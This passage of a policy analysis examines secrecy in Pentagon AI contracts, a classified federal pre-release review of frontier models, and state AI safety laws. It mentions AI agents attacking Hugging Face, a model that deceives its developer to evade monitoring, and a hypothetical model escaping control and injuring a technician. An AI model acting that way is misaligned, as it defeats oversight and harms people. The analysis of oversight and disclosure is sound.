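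The February 27 version still has a heading for the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government blacked out all the text under it. The heading is fair evidence that the Pentagon was buying work on models meant for national security, but it doesn't show how often those models refuse requests. Khlaaf takes "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none. The phrase could also describe a model that answers more questions for military users while its other filters keep working. That reading would fit OpenAI's public statement that it removes no key safeguards. If OpenAI published refusal rates for its military and public models on the same set of requests, outsiders could see how much they differ.

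Less is known about Gemini and Grok. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on August 31. Vincent's September article calls the models there "government-tuned", which could mean extra training on military material or different settings on the commercial product.

Nvidia's agreement centers on Nemotron, a family of open models whose internal architecture users can inspect and modify, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Academics can therefore examine the original models even if the Pentagon never describes any changes it makes. By contrast, Reflection had not yet released any model to the public, as Warren pointed out in July, so outsiders had no commercial version to test.

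Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that about 90 percent of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Most of that work now runs on models from companies whose contracts have not been publicly discussed in court to the extent that Anthropic's have.

### What the dispute with Anthropic brought out

Anthropic lost its place on the classified networks because it would not drop two limits on the military's use of Claude. It named both in a public post during the negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their wording from a September 25 opinion by the federal appeals court in Washington: the contract prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans."

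The judges also described the Pentagon's side of the negotiations. In January, Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept that language, and the company refused. The January instruction helps explain why the May announcement has the same lawful-use term for eight very different companies.

The case also brought out facts about the model. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government's evidence covered two disputes: Claude had turned down questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had complained that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government abandoned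 its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. An outside evaluator would want to know all of this, but the parties chose their evidence to win a lawsuit, and a few refusals at one agency aren't enough to calculate a refusal rate.

Interviews with officials are a weaker source. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, according to *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a repost of a news story. Those limits are much broader than the two in the court's opinion. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary terms of service or been exaggerating. More filings could clear this up, since Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request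 on November 18.

Press reports have covered how the military used Claude more than they have covered the contract. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report from March that U.S. Central Command used Claude for "target identification" in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he didn't know whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike there that killed 120 schoolchildren. Even if a developer is willing to show an auditor everything it has, it may have no record of what its model did on a military network.

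### Which of these details are classified?

Few of the missing details are known to be classified. The secret data on Impact Level 6 networks is classified, and so are prompts and answers that reveal it. The 2025 contracts also provided for some briefings in classified settings, and the government has classified part of its nuclear testing with Anthropic.

Companies withhold other details for commercial reasons. The weights, training data and filter settings of the closed commercial models were trade secrets before the Pentagon became a customer. The Intercept reports that some text about later purchases under the 2025 contracts was blacked out for business confidentiality and military secrecy, but it doesn't specify which reason applies to which passages.

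For most of the rest, an outsider can't tell the reason:

- the "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 agreement, which the government blacked out completely;
- the final wording on "OpenAI Mission Models";
- the full agreements that Google and xAI signed for classified networks;
- what "government-tuned" means for any of the models;
- whether anyone tested the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, and what later tests found.

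Any of these could be classified, controlled but unclassified, covered by a contract's secrecy clause or a trade secret. Some of the documents may not exist. For instance, the papers The Intercept received on Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but such a section would most likely be in those companies' classified-network agreements, which the outlet was still waiting for in September.

Some of the terms of use, however, are public. OpenAI posted its main clauses a day after signing, and judges quoted Anthropic's in a public opinion, so those terms were evidently not classified. The other companies' terms probably aren't classified either, though the Pentagon or the companies may have other grounds for withholding them. Searches turned up no public DD Form 254, which lists what a contractor must protect, for any of these agreements.

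## What does the secret federal review of new models withhold?

Since June 2026, federal agencies have also been able to examine some frontier models before release, whether or not the Pentagon plans to buy them. Executive Order 14409 set up this review and classified the test. Officials have also refused to publish the review's rules, which the order did not classify. In October, they defended that refusal partly on national security grounds.

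### The steps in the order

In section 3 of the order, the White House gave federal agencies 60 days, until August 1, to set up the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, share responsibility for it. The process has five steps:

1. The agencies develop a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and they set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
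2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets that definition.
3. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official who coordinates cyber policy), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon officials.
4. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which receive it early.
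5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore end before the trusted partners get the model, not when the public does. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, welcomed the cut because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is about 21 working days, roughly the time Charnock and colleagues assume for their first two access levels, but the order sets 30 days as a maximum.

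The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could fall below the threshold and still help someone build a biological weapon. A designation means only that the NSA considers the model highly capable at cyber tasks, not that the model has failed a safety test.

Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that developers cannot refuse the designation, even though they can refuse to hand over a model. He added that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the designation. The order doesn't explain how the NSA would assess a model that its developer had not submitted, though the agency could presumably test it after release.

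The order lets agencies decide whether to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A developer might never learn how its own model scored, though an outside researcher could in principle receive the result. The order does not require even a summary for the public.

The access in step 4 is subject to "appropriate" confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. These seem meant mainly to stop government testers from leaking a company's secrets. The order doesn't specify whether they also bind the developer. If they do, a developer might be unable to tell an auditor about a flaw that government testers found, even if the flaw was unclassified. The answer should be in the framework, which sets the detailed terms of the review.

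Section 3 also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. That limit applies only to Section 3, and ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used separate export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend two models. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that disputes a designation would need another legal basis to challenge it.

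The government may learn details from participating companies that private auditors struggle to get. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says these companies may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also warns that a federal collection of such details could attract attackers. That risk justifies protecting the collection, but not hiding the rules for building it.

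### Security help inside the companies

Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The threats it lists include malicious distillation, in which an outsider copies a model's abilities by training a new model on its answers.

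The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, help vetting employees, joint security research and stronger protection for data centers. Agencies may also offer technical support similar to what defense contractors get.

A developer could therefore come under government secrecy rules without selling anything to the Pentagon. If NSA staff took part in a red-team exercise, the government would have helped produce the findings, so it could classify any that met the other conditions in Obama's order. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to name their partners or publish findings from the exercises.

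The memorandum also orders agencies to write standard methods for testing national security AI "at appropriate classification levels" and to publish them "where appropriate", so outsiders may see some of them. A classified annex was due by September 3, so the published memorandum does not contain the whole policy.

### A finished framework that few can read

On August 3, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing that cites Axios. Constantin (2026) likewise wrote in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is neither classified nor public.

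The next day, Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House did not plan to release the document and would give details only to participating companies. Axios relied on three unnamed sources, and the White House declined to comment. Axios also noted that the order does not require publication.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reviewed a draft of the framework and sent joint comments, according to Politico reporting summarized in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. They asked the government not to interfere with developers' A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, and the White House reportedly agreed. The framework also reportedly leaves out open models, which outsiders can test themselves because anyone can download the weights.

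Five Democratic senators had written to the administration on August 3: Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly. According to Campus Technology, they called for a public framework and asked:

- how the government would decide that a model is a national security risk;
- which agencies would make the decision;
- whether independent experts would take part;
- how a developer could appeal or fix the problem.

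The senators wanted an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. No public reply had come to light by early December. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

### The records lawsuit

On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit advocacy group, asked four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework's text, the terms on which companies take part, the names of participants, the legal basis for the program and related records. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It also asked about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House launched in July under another section of the same order.

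The group sued on September 1, asking the court to order the agencies to finish their search by September 15 and release whatever they lawfully could by September 30 (Protect Democracy, 2026).

On September 15, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) described the first release in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It consisted of 132 pages from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The pages did not reveal the rules, but they did show that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

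Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to produce the key documents anyway, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. In a letter of October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the accompanying index:

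| Record | Length and date | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages, July 31 | National security; a 2015 cybersecurity law; privilege for internal government advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 pages, May 24 | Privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners for a covered model | 46 pages, June 25 to September 17 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

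The government cited the draft order as its record on the program's legal authority. The index lists no document described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified records, but in August the official described the framework as unclassified. The official may have been mistaken, or someone may have classified the document later. Obama's order allows officials to classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under the direction of senior agency leaders. It may also be that only a few lines are classified, such as a description of the threshold. The government would then ordinarily have to release whatever it could separate from those lines, but according to the letter, it can separate nothing.

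Even if a judge rejected that claim, the framework might stay secret on the other two grounds, though both have weaknesses. The 2015 law protects cybersecurity information that companies share, so it seems to fit a company's customer list better than rules the government wrote. The privilege for internal deliberations normally covers advice given before a decision, but this document is final and officials have discussed it with companies. No ruling on any of these arguments was publicly known by early December.

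### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had been the most likely source of public federal findings about frontier models. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major models before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests. Any publication therefore depended on the center's own practice.

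That practice ended in 2026. Hickok (2026), who has no firsthand knowledge of the request, cites news reports from June in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that the administration had asked CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it assessed. The Associated Press confirmed the halt in November but gave no official reason, so it could be a secrecy decision, a result of turmoil at the center, or both.

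Officials hired a director for the center in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the center's parent institute has since run it as acting director. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The Associated Press also reported in its November 8 story that officials had recently asked staff at the center, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials who knew of the discussions and spoke anonymously. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

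Critics told the news agency that political staff might soften or alter findings to suit the industry, but its story describes no case of this. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. If the center still publishes nothing, outsiders will be unable to tell who was right.

The White House has also created a Super Intelligence Force, named for Trump's preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that these appointments show that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The appointments are consistent with his view, although neither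 man's job by itself makes a safety finding classified.

On December 3, the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. They also agreed to announce how they will set up internal controls. CNA reports no date for publishing the auditors' findings.

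### What is classified and what is only unpublished

An auditor who asks about the review might hear that all of it is secret. The legal status of its parts differs:

| Information | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Benchmark tests and the threshold | Classified |
| Annex to NSPM-11 | Classified |
| Text of the framework | Unpublished; an official called it unclassified in August, but the government claimed the national security exemption in October |
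| Names of trusted partners | Withheld on national security and business grounds |
| Which models the NSA has designated | Unpublished; the order does not specify whether a designation is classified |
| Number of reviews | No published count |
| Results for each model | Unpublished; some may be classified because they come from the classified benchmark |
| Appeals | The order provides none; the framework might |

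Some of these facts would reveal little about the tests. It would not help an attacker to know how a developer can appeal or how many models agencies reviewed in a year, except perhaps if they reviewed only one or two. A detailed score is more sensitive because it could show which attacks a model can carry out.

### Does the review need this much secrecy?

The administration has given few reasons in public. In August, the unnamed official in effect claimed that the White House may withhold unclassified material, but identified no harm from releasing it. The October letter is more specific. According to Bot Mutiny, it warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and says the messages are being withheld because the partners' names come from companies' confidential customer lists.

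Even critics accept some secrecy for the benchmark. Hickok grants that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. If the tests were published, attackers could also use them to improve their own systems, and developers could train on the questions, which would make later scores meaningless.

The dispute is over what the government withholds beyond the test itself. In *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) argues that the government could publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria for judging one, while using narrow restrictions to protect dangerous details. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation. An attacker would learn very little from a general definition, such as "can break into well-defended networks without human help",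 though an exact one might reveal the threshold.

Londoño also argues that a secret evaluation defeats its purpose, which he takes to be giving the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. The order describes early access for the government and help for critical infrastructure, but it doesn't provide for a public second opinion or mention certifying that a model is safe. His objection is stronger if a company cites the review to reassure customers, because those customers could not learn what the government tested or found.

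Other critics worry about favoritism. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a left-right coalition wants the document published and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents Protect Democracy's argument that the administration has used regulatory power to set companies against one another. Early access to the draft gives the largest developers an advantage. None of these sources shows that a company got a better result because of this access, but outsiders would need to see the criteria and outcomes to check.

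Hickok objects that the order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role. Congress can still ask, as the five senators did, but without a reporting requirement, Congress depends on the administration's willingness to answer.

Protect Democracy points to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI and two outside evaluators published detailed accounts of it within about six weeks, but researchers working to prevent another such attack can't tell whether the federal review tests for the same failure. They may repeat the government's work or overlook a problem that the government also missed.

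Secrecy can also hide weak testing. The Brennan Center notes that CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA may have enough experts to make up for this, but outsiders can't tell because no test results have been published.

A Semafor columnist gives a less alarming explanation. He agrees that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, but he doubts that officials are hiding a mature safety test, because he thinks none exists yet. He thinks the review mainly gives the government a head start in understanding what new models can do, and that knowledge about offensive cyber capabilities is worth keeping private anyway.

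The October index partly supports him, since a seven-page framework can't contain much detail about testing. But the index also lists 28 messages clearing trusted partners for a covered model, the earliest dated five weeks before the framework. So however basic their tests may have been, officials were already deciding who could use a powerful model before its release.

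## What can states still demand from a developer that does defense work?

The federal review is voluntary, but state law applies to developers whether or not they take part. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois' audit requirement begins a year later. None of the three laws exempts a company because the Pentagon is a customer. But all three let developers redact text to protect national security, and no state can order a company to release classified information.

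These laws reach well beyond the three states. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they cover any developer whose models people there can use, including nearly every major frontier company. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

### What SB 53 requires

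The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

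A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside evaluators and secures unreleased model weights. It must follow the framework and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The framework applies to the company's frontier models in general, with no exception for those it sells to the government. A company that relaxed its rules for military customers might therefore have to announce the change.

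Developers must also publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every report must include basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet the reporting requirement with a system card that contains all this information.

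A military version of a model may need its own report. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, and the act doesn't exclude government users. It does exclude access mainly for development or evaluation, so giving CAISI a model to test would not count as deployment. If a developer substantially modified a model by training it further on intelligence reports, supplying that version to the Pentagon would probably require a new report. The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model qualifies.

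The missing system cards for Claude Gov and the other military versions raise a question under SB 53, but they don't prove that anyone broke the law. Some versions date from before 2026, some may differ too little from the commercial model to need a report, and a contract may forbid one. But a policy of not publishing system cards for government models is not by itself enough to justify leaving them out under SB 53.

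Developers have two other duties to report to the state rather than the public. One is that a large developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets in writing. Use by the Pentagon is not internal use, so these summaries would contain little about a military deployment.

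The developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The term covers only:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of the weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
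- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

If a foreign spy stole a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft. A newly discovered way past a safety filter also doesn't count as an incident in itself.

### What the developer may black out

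SB 53 lets a developer make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

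Ordinarily, a reader might learn that the company removed two paragraphs on cyber testing because they contained classified results. An auditor could then ask which agency classified them. If even the test's existence is classified, the company may say nothing about the omission.

A company can also avoid visible redactions, because the act requires summaries and a careful lawyer can write one with nothing secret to black out. The company must still summarize every assessment it made under its framework, but those may not include a test that the government ran on its own initiative. At most, the company would have to mention such a test when describing the role of outside evaluators.

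SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company knows from a classified test that its model gives useful help with a weapon. It may have to keep the result secret, but that doesn't entitle it to publish an assurance that the model gives no such help, when it could leave the assurance out.

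The redaction rule applies when a developer "publishes documents", so it gives no express right to black out incident reports or the summaries for OES, perhaps because lawmakers expected the state to keep them confidential. Federal law still prevents a company from putting classified facts in either. To keep trade secrets out of an incident report, the company would have to rely on how little the report requires, which is only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the event involved internal use.

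The five-year rule can conflict with the federal limit, normally two years, on keeping material from a classified contract. A developer that obeyed the federal limit could no longer have the original by the time a state lawyer questioned the redaction.

### Where SB 53 gives way to the federal government

**Lawful federal activity.** The definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer doesn't have to assess the danger that the military will lawfully use its model in an attack that kills more than 50 people. The exclusion doesn't clearly cover a fault in the model that appears on a military network, since that risk comes from the model itself. It doesn't cover unlawful federal activity, but a company might not know, or might not want to say, that the government had broken the law.

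It also doesn't cover every kind of incident, because loss of control that causes an injury counts as a critical safety incident even if it doesn't meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

**Federal contracts.** Section 5(d) of SB 53 provides that the act does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar clause. Section 5 is part of the law, but SB 53 did not add it to the state codes, so someone who reads only the codified sections could miss it.

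"Strictly" presumably means that the company cannot obey both the contract and the act. A contract that forbids any release of test results would qualify. The Pentagon's standard disclosure clause is a less clear case, because it allows a release if the contracting officer approves. Under that clause, a company would have a good claim to a strict conflict only if it had asked for approval and been refused.

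A developer can withhold more under this clause than under the redaction rule, because nobody has to classify the information or identify a harm from releasing it. An agency and a developer could in effect write their own exemption into a contract, although they might have to defend the term in court. If the conflict removes the duty to publish a report, the developer also doesn't have to describe what is missing.

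As worded, the clause covers only contracts between the government and the developer. Claude Gov first reached the Pentagon through Anthropic's partners. A secrecy term in an agreement between a developer and such a partner would not qualify, even if the partner's federal contract contained the same term.

California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then follow the federal standard instead. That standard need not require reports to California, so OES could receive no incident reports from that developer. The substitution applies only to incident reporting, so the developer must still produce its framework and its transparency reports.

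The secret federal review of new models seems a poor candidate for designation by OES. The published order provides for testing before release but not for reporting incidents afterward, and OES could hardly designate a framework it isn't allowed to read.

**Public records.** Incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act. California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering national security and trade secrets. OES must also publish an annual report with anonymized totals, first due by January 1, 2027, and leave out anything that would compromise national security.

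The exemption therefore keeps even unclassified information from journalists and academics. California reasonably argues that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. But a total that covers only a few companies may be too vague to help a researcher understand what went wrong.

### The same flaw in two versions

The hypothetical company from earlier is a large developer with a commercial model and a version trained on Secret intelligence reports. Its cleared engineer has found a prompt that gets past both models' safeguards.

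SB 53 doesn't require the company to announce the flaw on the day she finds it. The flaw has hurt nobody, so it isn't a critical safety incident. But the company must follow its own framework. If the framework promises a new risk assessment whenever a major safeguard fails, the company must do one for the commercial model.

Two months later, the company releases a substantially modified commercial model. By then its commercial team has found the same weakness in its own tests. The transparency report must summarize that result, perhaps by stating that one kind of prompt defeated the biological weapons filter and that the company has repaired the filter. The company may redact the prompt to protect public safety. It would struggle to show that hiding the failure itself was necessary, since an attacker learns little from knowing that a repaired filter once failed.

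If the Pentagon has classified the prompt, federal law requires the company to leave it out. An agency might also claim the commercial team's discovery, as discussed earlier. While that dispute lasts, the company would probably redact the whole result and cite federal law.

The classified version may need a transparency report too. The company could publish the model's languages, general intended uses and restrictions unless the agency objected. It would redact or omit test results that reveal the intelligence or the system's weaknesses. If the contract banned any report on the project, the company would rely on Section 5(d) and publish nothing.

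| Question | Commercial version | Classified version |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company publish? | Basic facts and a summary of its risk assessments when it deploys a substantially modified model | The same, unless federal law or a strictly conflicting contract prevents it |
| What may it redact? | The prompt, and other details if redaction is necessary | Classified results, and possibly the fact that tests took place |
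| What does OES learn? | Nothing about the flaw unless an incident follows or it affects an internal-use assessment | Probably nothing without the agency's permission |
| Who can challenge a redaction? | The state attorney general | The attorney general in principle, but without access to the classified text |

Suppose a criminal uses the prompt on the commercial model to make a pathogen that injures 60 people. The company has 15 days to tell OES when this happened and why it qualifies as an incident, and to give a short statement of what occurred. It can leave out the classified prompt, so OES would know that a safeguard had failed but might not learn how.

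An accident on the military network would be harder to report. If the classified version of the model escaped control and injured a technician, the event would fit the definition of an incident. But the date, the place and the injury might all be classified, and the company could send OES only what the defense agency cleared.

**Challenging an excessive redaction.** Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, which run up to $1 million per violation. The attorney general would argue that an unnecessary redaction made the report noncompliant. SB 53 doesn't expressly entitle the attorney general or OES to see the unredacted version, though the attorney general could probably demand unclassified text with an ordinary investigative subpoena. The state would need the federal agency's cooperation to see classified text.

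A researcher could complain to the attorney general but couldn't collect the penalty. Someone could conceivably sue under California's general unfair competition law, but a plaintiff must have lost money or property, and it would be hard to show that a redacted paragraph caused such a loss. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private suits for violations of their acts.

### Could an auditor without a clearance finish the work?

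SB 53 requires a company to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but not to hire an auditor. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to check whether it has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements.

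Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published. To protect national security or trade secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, limit note-taking and copying, and maintain confidentiality.

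These arrangements should work for trade secrets and sensitive test results on a commercial model. They don't work for a Secret document, because someone without a clearance may not read it even in a locked room. The act doesn't mention clearances. Because its list of security protocols is open-ended, a developer might argue that requiring a clearance is a permissible "security protocol", but only the federal government can grant one. Even a cleared auditor would need a federal official to accept that an Illinois compliance audit gave them a need to know.

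An auditor without a clearance could still do part of the audit of a classified version. They could check whether the framework covers government deployments, whether the right executives approved the release and whether the company explained its redactions, but they couldn't confirm that the classified test results were accurate. The audit report must describe its methods and the information reviewed, so an honest auditor should state that limit. It is unclear whether a report with this gap would fully satisfy the act.

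State officials would see even less than the auditor. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act still permits the redactions if either office asks for access to the report.

Illinois has no clause like Section 5(d), so a contract term does not automatically override its law. The law lets a developer follow a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent independent audits. A voluntary NSA test would not meet that condition.

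The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul first signed required an annual audit and gave the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Lawmakers then replaced that text, and the amendments became law on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final act omits both the audit and whistleblower protections.

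The remaining provisions of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* resemble SB 53, with the same grounds for redaction and the same five-year retention rule. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. If a company follows a designated federal reporting standard instead, it must send New York a copy of each report at the same time, a requirement California's law lacks. Federal secrecy rules could still keep classified details out of that copy.

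California passed two laws on auditors in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, after which an unregistered person may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". According to the official digest, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the law also sets rules on auditors' independence and lets people report misconduct. The digest doesn't mention any requirement that developers hire an auditor or let auditors see company files.

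The other law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system of independent verification organizations. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says these organizations must have appropriate expertise and will assess AI systems and models. The state must certify them by January 1, 2028, according to the office's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. As an example of how much outside evaluators may depend on the companies they examine, the same page reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI.

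| Law | Independent audit | Could someone without a clearance complete it? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None required | No audit to complete |
| Illinois SB 315 | Every year from 2028 | Yes for unclassified material; otherwise only with a stated gap |
| New York RAISE Act | None in the final text | No audit to complete |
| California AB 1405 | Registers auditors from 2029 | Yes for unclassified work; registration gives no access to secrets |
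| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessments by certified organizations | Yes for unclassified work; certification is not a clearance |

### What the Constitution allows states to demand

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. This applies even if the state law, like Illinois's, has no clause yielding to federal law. Courts find a conflict when a company can't obey both laws or when the state law obstructs a federal purpose. A state order to publish a test result classified as Secret would fail on either ground.

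A state could ignore an official's preference for silence, because that preference is not federal law. A secrecy term in a contract falls somewhere between federal law and an official's preference. California has already said it will yield if such a term strictly conflicts with its requirements. In Illinois or New York, the developer would have to show that federal law protects the term. It might cite *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), in which the Supreme Court allowed federal interests in military procurement to displace some state liability claims even though no statute expressly did so.

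Under the doctrine of intergovernmental immunity, states also may not regulate the federal government directly, or discriminate against it or the companies it deals with. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a workers' compensation law that singled out people doing federal work at the Hanford nuclear site. SB 53 applies to large developers whoever their customers are, so it doesn't discriminate in this way.

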